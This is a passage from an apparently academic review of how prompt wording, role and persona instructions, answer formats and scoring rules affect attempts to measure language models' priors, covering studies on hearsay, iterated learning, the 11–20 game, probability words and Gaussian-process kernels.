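The hearsay wording seems to have shifted the general level of the answers as well as the weight of the evidence. If it had only lowered trust, both increases and decreases should have shrunk. In OLMo-2 only the increases shrank, while in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash most of the shrinkage was in the decreases. Averaged over both sentences, the wording lowered OLMo-2's answers by about 5 points and raised GPT-6.1 Sol's by about 3. Jhang treats the breakdown by sentence type as exploratory.

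The share of answers that moved the wrong way also rose under the reported wording, from 14.6% to 17.3% in Qwen3-8B, from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2 and from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang takes this as a sign that reporting changes the direction of some updates. Part of the increase could be noise, since random variation between calls reverses a small movement more easily than a large one.

Nobody collected human probabilities for these items, so the experiment can't show whether the models discounted hearsay too much or too little. Some discount is sensible, because adding "someone said that" changes the evidence as well as the wording. The answer format sometimes had a larger effect. When the models listed five weighted estimates instead of one probability, s fell by 7.9 points in Qwen3-8B and 13.7 in OLMo-2, but by only 2.5 in GPT-6.1 Sol.

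The prompts in the GPT-4 study also present evidence in different ways. A book on ancient Egypt gives the length of a pharaoh's reign so far, a timer shows how long the cake has been in the oven, and the man's age is stated without a source. For poems, a friend quotes her favorite line and mentions its number. Favorite lines may well be opening or closing lines more often than chance would predict, so a thoughtful respondent would not use the experimenters' uniform likelihood, which treats every line as equally likely to be quoted.

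Iterated learning can still settle close to the prior when the learner misjudges how reliable the evidence is. The two-hypothesis learner from the discussion of temperature has a prior of 0.6 for A and sees evidence that is right 80% of the time. If it samples from its posterior but thinks the evidence is right only 65% of the time, the chain settles at a 0.61 probability of A. If it thinks the evidence is worthless, every answer is a draw from the prior and the chain gives exactly 0.60. Too much trust does more harm in this example. A learner who thinks the evidence is right 95% of the time settles at 0.54, and one who thinks it is infallible settles at 0.50, where the prior has no influence. Wording that makes ten coin flips sound conclusive could therefore distort the estimate of the prior more than wording that makes them sound unreliable.

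### A shared prior with an offset for each prompt

Cheng and colleagues give the effect of a prompt a place in their equations. They describe the model's probabilities by log-ratios. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two are 6 and 3 times as probable as the third, and the log-ratios are 1.79 and 1.10. For prompt i, they assume

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + ηᵢ

where yᵢ contains the observed log-ratios, u is a prior shared by all prompts, δᵢ is an offset for the evidence in that particular prompt, and ηᵢ is random noise. An offset of 0.69 doubles the odds of an answer relative to the reference answer.

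An ideal paraphrase leaves the offset unchanged, while new evidence or a new cover story may change it for good reason. Researchers observe only the sum of u and the offset, so raising u by 1 and lowering every offset by 1 predicts exactly the same answers. Fixing the offsets therefore requires something outside the data. Cheng and colleagues assume a known rule that assigns each prompt its evidence, but no such rule exists for ordinary questions, and they leave learning one to future work. A researcher could instead require the offsets to average zero, but the "prior" would then be an average over the prompts they happened to write.

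Both experiments with language models avoid the problem by using prompts that are supposed to contain no evidence, so they can hold the offset constant. In the cipher task with random letters, Gemma 3 4B put much of its probability on one of the 26 possible shifts, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher moves each letter three places. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

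The other experiment used the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions whose context doesn't determine the answer. They sorted the options into three groups (in line with the stereotype, against it, and unknown) and estimated a separate prior for each of six topics, including age, religion and disability.

The estimated distributions show differences that the benchmark's usual score doesn't capture. Gemma 3 4B had similar positive scores for disability and religion, meaning that it leaned toward the stereotype on both. On disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and a good deal to both of the other answers, which is mainly overconfidence. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown", and the rest leaned toward the stereotype.

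Cheng and colleagues also report fairly narrow credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, and take them as a sign that the priors are well identified and stable. That reading goes too far if stability means getting the same prior from a different wording. With the noise level fixed, their equations give each log-ratio in u a posterior variance of

1 / (m/σ² + τ)

where m is the number of prompts, σ² is the assumed variance of the noise, and τ sets how strongly the analysis pulls u toward zero before seeing any answers. The observed answers don't appear in this formula. More prompts always narrow the interval, however much the answers disagree.

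Suppose a question has two possible answers. Half of the wordings lead the model to give the first answer a probability of 88%, and the other half 12%, which are log-ratios of +2 and −2. With σ² and τ set to 1, ten such prompts give an estimate of 50% and a 95% interval from 36% to 64%. A thousand prompts narrow the interval to 48% to 52%, although no wording produced an answer near 50%.

Estimating the noise from the data would widen the last interval only to 47–53%. The interval describes uncertainty about the average over many prompts, and that average is close to 50%. Predicting the effect of the next wording requires the spread between wordings, which doesn't shrink as prompts are added. Prompts that share a template cause a further problem, because any offset they share ends up in u. Thousands of random strings after the same question would measure the prior under that question very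 precisely but give no information about the prior under a reworded one.

### Stable answers to one prompt

Repeating a prompt tests something different from rewording it. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on genes in lung cancer patients. One task was to pick the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each model answered each prompt ten times at temperature 0 and gave almost identical answers.

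Two prompts for the same gene-listing task differed by a few phrases. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 of 20 genes, Claude Opus 4.5's shared all 20, and Gemini 3's shared 3. Repeating one prompt ten times would have made all three models look reliable, because models give nearly the same answer each time at the temperature of 0 used here.

The two prompts set different criteria, although Riasat describes them as semantically equivalent. Under one, the model must weigh both the size of a gene's effect and its statistical significance. Under the other, it must rank primarily by effect size and use significance only to break ties. Gemini 3's lists may have differed because it followed both instructions. On an almost identical version of the first prompt, it matched a reference ranking based on significance alone, and a ranking by effect size could easily pick other genes. Claude Opus 4.5's perfect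 agreement between the prompts is less impressive because none of the genes it chose on that same version were in the reference list.

The case illustrates the difference between repeating a prompt and rewording it, but it doesn't show how much a true paraphrase would change the results. Comparing the first prompt with its near-copy, which has the same criterion but fewer formatting rules, would have been a cleaner test.

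In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave small models the same pair of sentences with instructions that emphasized support, contradiction or missing information, and checked whether the answers moved toward the emphasized relation. Recording the direction of a shift helps to separate compliance, such as finding more contradictions when the prompt emphasizes them, from instability, such as answers that change unpredictably between synonyms. Instability of this kind makes a model a poor instrument for measuring a prior.

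### How much paraphrases change agreement with people

Psychologists who use language models are well aware that wording can affect the results. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), a review, lists sensitivity to wording and formatting among the threats to comparisons with people. It also lists a general tendency to answer yes, which can make a model look more human than it is. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), which presents software that automatically varies the wording of cognitive tests, points out that many studies still use a single prompt.

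*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) measured how rewording a prompt affects agreement with human results. Models played the participants in psychology experiments, and each prompt had three versions containing the same information. One opened with "You are participating", another with "Imagine you are a person" and the third with "You have been recruited". The layout of the participant's details and the task instructions also varied.

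Across four combinations of model and experiment, the agreement score differed by at most 13.3 percentage points between the best and worst of three wordings. In every combination, the gap between the best and worst of four designs for the simulated participant was larger, ranging from 3.2 to 24.4 points. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of design relative to wording, because the range of four values tends to be about 20% wider than the range of three even when the two matter equally. A gap of 13 points is still large enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores. All three parts of the prompt changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. The score also measures agreement on experimental findings, which is only indirectly related to a prior.

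It is unclear whether newer models vary less. In the hearsay experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers shifted more with the source of the evidence than Qwen3-8B's did (5.4 points against 2.0), but the larger shift may reflect better judgment. A fair comparison would need to test several generations of models on paraphrases that preserve the meaning, and include human answers to the same items.

Such paraphrases are hard to write, and researchers increasingly leave the job to a language model. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of illusions about time, uses a prompt that ranks fluency and matching length above preserving the core meaning of each pair of sentences, and lets the model leave out details to achieve them. That might be harmless in many experiments, but in a question about priors a small detail can determine the likelihood. The lifespan question in the GPT-4 study is about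 a "random" man of a given age. An editing model could easily drop "random" as unnecessary, yet it is the question's only hint about how the experimenter chose the man.

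## Role and persona instructions

Every prompt in the GPT-4 study begins by telling the model who it is or what job it has. For lifespans, the opening line is "You are an expert at predicting future events." A role instruction like this leaves the evidence unchanged, but it can change the question from "What do you expect?" to "What would this person say?" A model whose answers change with its role may therefore be following the instruction, so the change alone doesn't show that its prior is unstable.

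One way to picture this is to treat the model as a mixture of speakers. If s is a kind of speaker, the probability of answer a to question q is

P(a|q) = Σ_s P(s|q) P(a|q, s)

A role instruction puts most of the weight P(s|q) on one kind of speaker. This can change the answers a lot even though P(a|q, s), the model's prediction for each speaker, stays the same. The weights are still there when the prompt gives no role. Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, so a prompt with no role probably measures what that character would say.

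### The roles in the GPT-4 study

Zhu and Griffiths assigned GPT-4 a different role for almost every task.

| Task | Role in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | Participant in a psychology experiment |
| Genes and proteins | Researcher at a biotechnology company |
| The other four causal stories | Pencil company employee, medical researcher, animal researcher or physics researcher |
| Lifespans, cakes and the three future events | Expert at predicting future events |
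| Film grosses | Expert at forecasting movie revenue |
| Film running times | Expert at predicting running times |
| Poems | Expert at predicting the length of poems |
| Pharaohs | Expert at estimating how long pharaohs ruled |

Each task has only one role, so the reported agreement is between people and GPT-4 in that role, and we can't attribute it to the model alone.

After giving GPT-4 the role of a participant, the coin prompt adds, "Your task is to evaluate the bias in a coin." This wording might lead a respondent to expect a biased coin, which would favor the U-shaped distribution that the chains produced.

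Cui and Yu reused the same role instructions with all six of their models. The models gave similar answers about lifespans, where they all answered as experts, but different answers about coins, where they all answered as participants. Their priors may differ more about coins than about lifespans. Or the models may all imitate an expert in a similar way, by quoting life expectancy figures, but imitate a participant in a psychology experiment in different ways.

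### The reigns of pharaohs

The reigns of pharaohs are a good test of a role because people overestimate them. Zhu and Griffiths attribute this error to applying modern expectations about lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's answers were more accurate, but Zhu and Griffiths told it in the prompt that it was an expert on this question, and an expert should know better than a student. GPT-4 might have made the same mistake as people if the prompt had cast it as a participant in an experiment. Zhu and Griffiths tried neither that role nor a prompt without a role, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4's own expectations differ from people's.

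A simple model shows how large a difference to look for. Suppose the probability of a reign of t years is proportional to t × exp(−t/β), where a larger β means longer reigns. The likelihood is 1/t, as in the lifespan example, and cancels the factor t in the prior. For a pharaoh who has already ruled for s years, the posterior is then proportional to exp(−t/β) for all t above s, and its median is

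s + β ln 2

Students in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study estimated a typical pharaoh's reign at 30 years. Taking that as the median of the prior gives β ≈ 17.9, so they should add about 12 years to the time a pharaoh has already served. An expert who put the typical reign at 15 years (an invented figure) would add about 6. For a pharaoh 11 years into his reign, the students would therefore predict a total of about 23 years and the expert about 17. A researcher could look for this gap by asking a model single questions under each role, without running any chains.

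### Crossing roles with tasks

To separate role from task, researchers would need to run every task under every role. A basic version would run the study's nine main tasks under three conditions: no role, a participant in a psychology experiment, and an expert. The role lines should stay the same across tasks, since "expert at forecasting movie revenue" and "expert at predicting future events" may not be equivalent. With 100 chains of 12 rounds, and two questions per round for the gene tasks, the experiment would take 39,600 model calls. Testing several wordings of each role would multiply that number, but it would show whether an effect comes from the role or from its wording.

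Lifespans would serve as a control because people estimate them accurately. A model that plays both roles correctly should give similar typical lifespans as a participant and as an expert, but it should give longer reigns for pharaohs as a participant than as an expert.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three conditions give the same priors in every task | The agreement with people doesn't depend on the role, but the model may be ignoring roles altogether |
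| The participant role lengthens the reigns of pharaohs and leaves lifespans alone | The model can distinguish what people believe from what is true |
| The participant role shifts both, by similar proportions | The role changes the general style of answering, and agreement with people depends on it |
| The participant role moves answers away from people's | The model has a poor picture of participants, so the role can't stand in for them |

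In the second case, the condition without a role would be the most informative. If its answers matched the expert's, the model's default estimates of reign lengths would be accurate, though it could also reproduce people's overestimates when given the participant role. If they matched the participant's, the model would overestimate reigns as people do until the prompt told it to be an expert.

The comparison should cover the spread of the answers as well as their center, since a model that imitates one typical participant well may still give answers that vary much less than the pooled human answers.

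### Roles in the 11–20 money request game

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, varied the role in an economic game. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Requesting n therefore pays, on average,

n + 20 × P(the other player requests n + 1)

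so the best request depends on what a player expects of the other. Someone who expects 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The most typical human request was 17.

In early 2024, Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions with each model at a temperature of 0.5 and compared the results with the choices of 108 people. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which on their scale ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no answers in common. They repeated the role conditions in October.

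| Model and role | Mean, April | Standard deviation, April | Standard deviation, October | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no role | 15.51 | 2.57 | 1.66 | 0.417 |
| GPT-3.5, rational player | 15.26 | 0.73 | 1.78 | 0.535 |
| GPT-3.5, human player | 15.27 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4, any of the three | 19.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.5025 |

Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a human player made it behave less like people. It had nearly the same effect as telling it to be rational, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was responding more to the presence of a role than to its meaning. The effect was also unstable. In April, the "rational" player's answers varied far less than those given without a role, but by October they varied slightly more.

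GPT-4 requested 19 every time in all three conditions. The roles may have had no effect on it, but constant answers can also hide a change. If a role had lowered the probability of 19 from 0.9999 to 0.99, a run at a temperature of 0.5 would almost never have shown it.

Gao and colleagues also collected choices from 143 Americans, along with their age, income, religion and other details, and put these details into the prompts. This made the models' answers neither more varied nor more human-like. The numbers are out of date because all of these models are now old, but the design is easy to repeat.

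They also tested whether the models could recall the rules of the experiment. When asked 100 times for the rules of a famous guessing game, the models were right 75–100% of the time, but they were almost never right about the rules of the 11–20 game. The same check would be useful for the pharaoh question, because the human error has been in the psychology literature since 2006, and a model told to act as a participant might reproduce it by recalling the study.

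### Expert roles in prior elicitation

Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, prompted models to state priors directly. They took their questions from an earlier study in which six psychology researchers gave the effect sizes and correlations they expected to be typical of their fields. They prompted the models to answer as an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert, at a temperature of zero. The expert role was the appropriate one for comparison with the human sample, because the humans were experts.

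The role had some effect, but changing the subfield of psychology it named made no noticeable difference. Most models centered their priors on a small effect of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4 centered its priors on about 0.5. For correlations, GPT-4's distribution had a single peak in the middle and other models' distributions had peaks at both ends. Neither shape closely resembled the experts' answers. Assigning an expert role was not enough to overcome these large differences.

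Some models gave more cautious priors in the expert role. Their priors were t distributions, which look like bell curves with heavier tails, and in the expert role the tails were heavier still. The degrees of freedom, which control how heavy the tails are, were always 30 for Mistral 7B and 5 for one version of Llama 70B. A value more than three scale units from the center has a probability of about 0.5% with 30 degrees of freedom and about 3% with 5. A role could therefore make values far from the center several times more probable without changing the most likely value, and a comparison of modes would miss this. But Selby and colleagues compared the distributions only qualitatively, so the size of the role's effect is unclear.

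### How much a persona should matter

If a role selects a population, it should shift a model's answers about as much as belonging to that population shifts people's. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much people's answers vary with their characteristics, using ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Characteristics such as age, gender and, in some datasets, political attitudes explained only 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. Even at 10.6%, knowing someone's characteristics would reduce the typical error in predicting their rating by only about 5%. By contrast, such characteristics explained 72% of the variance in votes in the 2012 US presidential election.

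Persona prompts helped models roughly in proportion to these percentages, which describe people. On survey questions, models with a persona prompt did better when personal characteristics predicted people's answers more strongly. The best 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Gains on the text ratings were modest and uneven. Persona prompts cut Llama 2 70B's average error on one toxicity dataset from 1.70 to 0.91 points on a five-point scale, but raised GPT-4's from 0.70 to 0.74.

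This supports using roles for questions on which groups really differ. It also gives researchers a way to detect caricature. A demographic role probably shouldn't change expectations about cake baking times much, so if it moved a model's answers by 20 minutes, the model would be exaggerating the difference between groups.

### Side effects of a role

A role can also change more than the researcher intended. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described a user as either risk-seeking or risk-averse, then asked models whether the user would choose a vivid orange phone case or a muted gray one. The user's attitude to risk affected the choice of color, and unrelated choices shifted in this way in all 13 models they tested, eight of them commercial.

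Some of this is reasonable, since the prompt didn't specify the user's taste in colors. Ren and colleagues therefore added a sentence stating either a definite preference, such as muted colors, or that the user had no preference. They tested five open models in 477 simulated situations, and counted a choice as affected if switching the attitude to risk (or, in some situations, patience) changed the distribution of answers by a total variation distance of more than 0.15. At most 3.6% of situations were affected when the user had a definite preference, compared with between 38% and 76% when the user had none. The shifts almost always went in the same direction as when the prompt didn't mention the preference, so averaging over more samples would not remove them.

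These side effects can distort measurements. In simulated choices between two investment funds with fixed returns, adding irrelevant color labels to the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points. The models had correctly reported that the investor had no color preference, so asking a model whether it understands its role isn't enough of a check.

An "expert" role might change the elicited prior by making a model's answers more confident, more cautious or more often round numbers, as well as better informed. If GPT-4 gave shorter and less varied estimates of pharaohs' reigns in the expert role, knowledge could explain the shorter estimates and a confident manner the narrower spread.

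### Obedience and agreement with people

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that respond more strongly to roles also represent people better. They studied 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a version of it with further training. They changed one attribute at a time and measured how much the change shifted the log odds of answering A instead of B.

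Training multiplied the average size of these effects by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair of models. At the upper end, a role that moved a base model from 50% to 60% would move the trained version from 50% to about 88%. But the more responsive version in a pair could fit human surveys less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this difference, which suggests that the trained models' answers were often too extreme. The adjustment didn't correct errors in the order of the groups, such as predicting that older people agree with a statement more than younger people when they agree less.

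The effects of roles also depended on wording. Zhou and colleagues estimated each attribute's effect under one set of prompts and used the estimates to predict answers under reworded prompts. In all six pairs they tested, estimates from the new wording predicted answers better than the old estimates with a single overall adjustment. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often hurt the predictions less. So even if a crossed experiment found that an expert role shortens the estimated reigns by six years, researchers couldn't subtract six years from results obtained with a different prompt. Larger models may be more consistent, but researchers would need to test that separately.

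### Selecting a population or tuning a parameter

Assigning a role can be a good way to select the population a model should resemble. A comparison with people has to specify that population because priors differ between groups. Students and Egyptologists, for example, expect different things of pharaohs. Describing the human sample in the prompt makes the question more exact, as when Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats or Republicans. By this standard, the expert roles in the GPT-4 study were a poor choice for a comparison with ordinary participants, even if they produced sensible answers.

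Researchers can keep changing the role until the model looks human. Suppose ten roles are equally good, and their measured distances from people vary only by chance, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will have a distance of about 0.22 on average. A researcher who reported only that role would seem to have made the model more human-like, even though the role was no better than the others. Choosing a separate role for each task increases the effect of chance. Gao and colleagues compare repeated adjustment of prompts and models to p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and publishing the one that works. Zhu and Griffiths don't report trying other roles, so there is no evidence that they selected roles this way, but readers can't tell how much their results depend on the roles they chose.

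Researchers can keep the benefit and limit the danger by basing the role on a description of the human sample before they see any results, and using the same role for every task. If they want to search for a better role, they can choose it on some tasks and report the agreement on the others. If the role does select a population, the model should reproduce that population's mistakes about pharaohs as well as its accuracy about lifespans.

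Even if a role passes this test, the result mainly shows that the model can predict people, which doesn't mean it shares their expectations. People normally use models as assistants rather than as participants in psychology experiments, so researchers would also need to measure a model's priors in the assistant role.

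## Answer format and scoring in numerical prediction and function extrapolation

A prompt also has to specify the form of the model's answer, whatever role the model plays. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for a bare number. A model with the same expectations can give different numbers when the prompt asks for an explanation, offers a list of options or changes the unit. When the model predicts an unknown function, researchers also need a rule for inferring a prior from the predictions, and that rule can favor one conclusion regardless of who made the predictions.

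### A bare number or an explanation

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, is described by each of eleven expressions, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain". In one prompt they asked for only an integer, and in another for an integer and a reason of three or four sentences. Each model answered each prompt ten times. The figures for people came from a synthesis of 20 earlier studies.

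When the models answered with a bare number, they ranked the expressions as people do and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other expressions, their numbers were higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The gap may be larger for negative expressions such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference was only about 2 points and statistically borderline.

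The shift also made the models more consistent than people. If "likely" and "unlikely" are exact opposites, their probabilities should sum to 100. People's answers sum to 85, and the models' answers sum to about 96.

Asking for a reason usually made a model's ten answers more alike, but it did not remove the upward shift, and it increased the differences between models. Some smaller models, such as Llama 3 8B, gave answers further from people's for "possible" and "probable". GPT-5.4 nano's answers for "impossible" became much more variable, and in one response it reversed the scale and answered 90. In several responses, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ignored the expression and estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur.

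These numbers are interpretations of words, not priors, but the same effect could distort a prior. Researchers who treat repeated answers as samples will report a narrower prior if the format makes the answers more alike. Letting a model answer in words causes a different error. If a model uses "possible" for 51%, researchers who converted its answer with the human figures would record 37%.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of reasoning before answering. Petridis and colleagues describe the explanation as coming before the final answer, but their prompt lists the number first and the reason second. A model that follows this order writes its number before its explanation. Unless it reasoned privately beforehand, the change must come from the request for an explanation rather than the explanation itself.

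### Listed options and their labels

A list of options gives the respondent hints about which answers are plausible and how finely to divide them. For example, the earlier bell curve for lifespans puts 17% of deaths before 60. A respondent whose answers fall halfway between this prior and an equal share for every option would give "under 60" a probability of 34% if the only other option were "60 or over". Splitting the upper option into four would lower that probability to 19%, although the respondent's prior is the same.

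A model can favor an answer partly because of its label. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.7 when A is "70 years" and B is "80 years", and with probability 0.6 after the two ages swap places. The probability of "70 years" is then 0.7 in the first order and 0.4 in the second, and a researcher who tried only one order would report one of those values. Averaging the log odds over both orders gives "70 years" a probability of about 0.56. The label A alone multiplies an answer's odds by nearly 1.9.

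Labeling the options with digits adds a risk when the answers are also numbers. If option 7 is "80 years", a high probability for the token "7" could mean that the model chose option 7 or that it was about to write an age in the seventies. Letters avoid this, but researchers still need to vary which letter goes with which answer.

Curve extrapolation can also be tested with either fixed options or free answers. Segert and Cohen (2021), in *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation*, adapted two tasks from human experiments to test neural networks. In both, the network receives the first 80 points of a curve. In one task it picks between two ready-made completions, and in the other it produces the remaining 20 points itself. Picking a completion shows which of the two the respondent prefers, but the respondent might not have drawn either one unprompted.

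### Units, rounding and the direction of a scale

Rounding can make identical priors look very different. Suppose people and a model have the same smooth prior over lifespans, but people answer to the nearest five years and the model answers to the nearest year. Only about a fifth of the model's answers fall on multiples of five, so the total variation distance is about 0.8. The Wasserstein distance is only 1.2 years, because rounding never moves an answer by more than two years. Five-year bins centered on the multiples of five would remove the difference.

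Models may use few distinct numbers for probabilities. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word that describes it, and in a separate call asked the model to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.4 returned only nine distinct numbers in 150 trials. With *k* evenly spaced numbers, even a perfectly consistent respondent misses the original by 25/*k* points on average, which is 2.8 points for nine numbers. GPT-5.4 missed by 5.0 points on average, so its small set of numbers could account for about half of the error. Mistral 7B missed by 27.0 points, more than the 25 points it would have missed by if it had always answered 50.

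Rounding matters more when the unit is larger. A model that rounds lifespans to the nearest ten can answer 70 or 80 in years, which are ten years apart, or 890 or 900 in months, which are only ten months apart. Switching from years to months could therefore turn a prior with a few spikes into a smooth one.

Petridis and colleagues noticed in preliminary tests that models sometimes reverse a scale, so they defined both ends in the prompt. A respondent who always means 90 but reverses one answer in five would produce a second peak at 10, which could be mistaken for a U-shaped prior. In iterated learning, the error also affects later rounds, because the reversed answer is used to generate the next round's evidence.

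Even reversing the direction of counting can change answers. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, showed 131 people a slanted line and a column of 11 dots, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. People's answers averaged 4.65 when they counted from the top and 6.36 when they counted from the bottom. The second average is equivalent to 5.64 from the top, a shift of about one dot. The shift was 1.4 dots for Qwen2.5-VL 32B, a model that accepts images, and 2.4 for the 7B version. In each direction, people and both models gave lower numbers than their answers in the other direction implied, as they would if they simply favored small numbers.

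### What people expect of unknown functions

Infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, so a prediction outside the range of the examples depends heavily on the prior. *The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) gives the sequence 9, 15, 21 as an example. Most people would continue it with 27, although another function through the same points gives 149.5 as the next value.

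Psychologists have used iterated learning to find out which functions people favor. In a 2007 experiment, 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. Each student learned from 50 pairs of bars, where the width of one bar determined the height of the other, and then set the heights for 50 widths, half of them new. These responses became the next student's examples. The first student in a chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Whatever the starting point, 28 chains ended with a rising straight line. Three ended with a falling line, and one had not settled. People's prior therefore seems to put most of its weight on rising lines and some on falling ones.

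The students never saw or wrote a number, so a language model given the same examples as decimals gets the same mathematical problem in a different format.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

Psychologists also describe expectations about curves with a Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions. It assigns a joint bell-shaped distribution to the outputs at any set of inputs. Its kernel is the formula that determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related, usually from the distance *d* between them. Two common kernels are

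squared exponential: k(d) = exp(−d²/2)

Matérn ½: k(d) = exp(−d)

Both are written here with a length scale of 1. A longer length scale stretches the curves horizontally, so that they change more slowly.

At a distance of 0.1, the squared exponential gives a correlation of 0.995 and the Matérn ½ gives 0.905. This small difference in correlation makes a large difference in uncertainty. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and we know one of them exactly, the output at an input 0.1 away still has a standard deviation of 0.10 under the squared exponential and 0.43 under the Matérn ½. Curves from the squared exponential are smooth, while those from the Matérn ½ are jagged, like a chart of stock prices.

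Wilson and colleagues showed people part of a curve, asked them to extend it, and searched for the kernel that made those extensions most probable. In one experiment, 20 people extended six curves in turn. Their predictions became more confident and more accurate as they learned about the family of curves, but the inferred kernel still gave distant points more influence on each other than the true kernel did.

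They also asked people to rank seven curves drawn through the same five points, collecting 200 rankings over four datasets. The curve with the statistically best length scale came first in 37% of the rankings. Among the other curves, people tended to prefer those that were too simple to those that were too complex.

This method needs more than one prediction per problem. In simulations with a known kernel, Wilson and colleagues recovered only the kernel's short-range pattern from one set of predictions and needed several sets to recover the rest. In their experiments with people, they treated different participants' predictions as repeated draws from one shared prior. A single language model can supply repeated draws if its answers vary.

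### Qwen 3's apparent preference for rough functions

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They generated functions from smooth and rough kernels, with random inputs between 0 and 29 and noisy outputs. Each model saw up to 49 examples as text and predicted the output for a new input, without explanation. They then calculated how probable each prediction was under Gaussian processes with different kernels, given the same examples.

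Most of these predictions were interpolations. After *n* random examples, the next random input lies outside their range with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 20% after nine examples and 4% after 49. The results are therefore better evidence of how models interpolate than of how they extrapolate.

The models' errors approached those of a Gaussian process as the number of examples grew, and were well below those expected from copying the output of the nearest example. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

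For functions of one input, the predictions of all three models were most probable under the rough Matérn ½ kernel and least probable under the squared exponential. Models from the Llama and Gemma families showed the same pattern. Akata and colleagues contrast this with earlier research finding that people favor smooth functions. But they didn't give people the task, and they acknowledge a problem with the scoring.

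### How the scoring favors rough kernels

A rough kernel leaves more uncertainty between examples, so its predictive distribution is broader. It therefore gives a low score even to answers close to the predicted value, but penalizes answers far from it only slightly. Suppose two kernels predict the same value, with a standard deviation of 1 for the smooth kernel and 4 for the rough one. This is about the ratio in the example above. The table shows the log-likelihood of answers at different distances from that value, where higher is better.

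| Distance of the answer | Smooth kernel | Rough kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −2.31 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −2.34 |
| 2 | −2.92 | −2.43 |
| 6 | −18.92 | −3.43 |
| Average of nine answers at 0 and one at 6 | −2.72 | −2.42 |

A respondent who matches the smooth kernel nine times out of ten, and makes one large mistake, appears to expect rough functions.

Akata and colleagues correct for this by adding an extra variance τ² to every predictive distribution, to allow for errors unrelated to the kernel. They estimate a single τ² from all the predictions and kernels together. In the example, τ² is about 2.2. The averages become −2.06 for the smooth kernel and −2.47 for the rough one, so the smooth kernel now scores higher.

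The correction also changed some of the results for the language models, whose predictions were then sometimes more probable under smoother kernels, depending on which functions the models had seen. When the researchers compared only squared exponential kernels, shorter length scales still fitted better. This is some evidence that the models' priors favor functions whose outputs change over short distances, but the claim that they favor jagged functions depends largely on the uncorrected scores.

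Akata and colleagues demonstrated the problem by scoring Gaussian processes in place of language models. Even when a smooth process predicted smooth functions, its predictions were more probable under the rough kernel. Broad distributions can't fully explain this. A process's best guess is the center of its own predictive distribution, and the density there is higher when the distribution is narrower, so a smooth process should score best under its own kernel. The predicting and scoring processes probably had different settings. Their kernel variances may have differed, since the methods section lists a variance of 0.001 for the functions and 1 for the scoring kernels.

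The size of the scores is another reason for caution. For Qwen 3 8B on smooth functions, the average log-likelihood was −6,390 under a squared exponential with a length scale of 8, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of more than 100 predictive standard deviations. A few very inaccurate answers could produce this average even if most predictions were good, so it would be useful to check the median or a score that limits the penalty for each answer.

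The preference seemed to reverse with more inputs. The best kernel was somewhat smoother for functions of two inputs and was the squared exponential for three or four. Akata and colleagues infer that the models' prior adapts to the number of inputs, but the prompt also changed, from "You are a number predictor" for one input to "You are a function approximator" for more than one.

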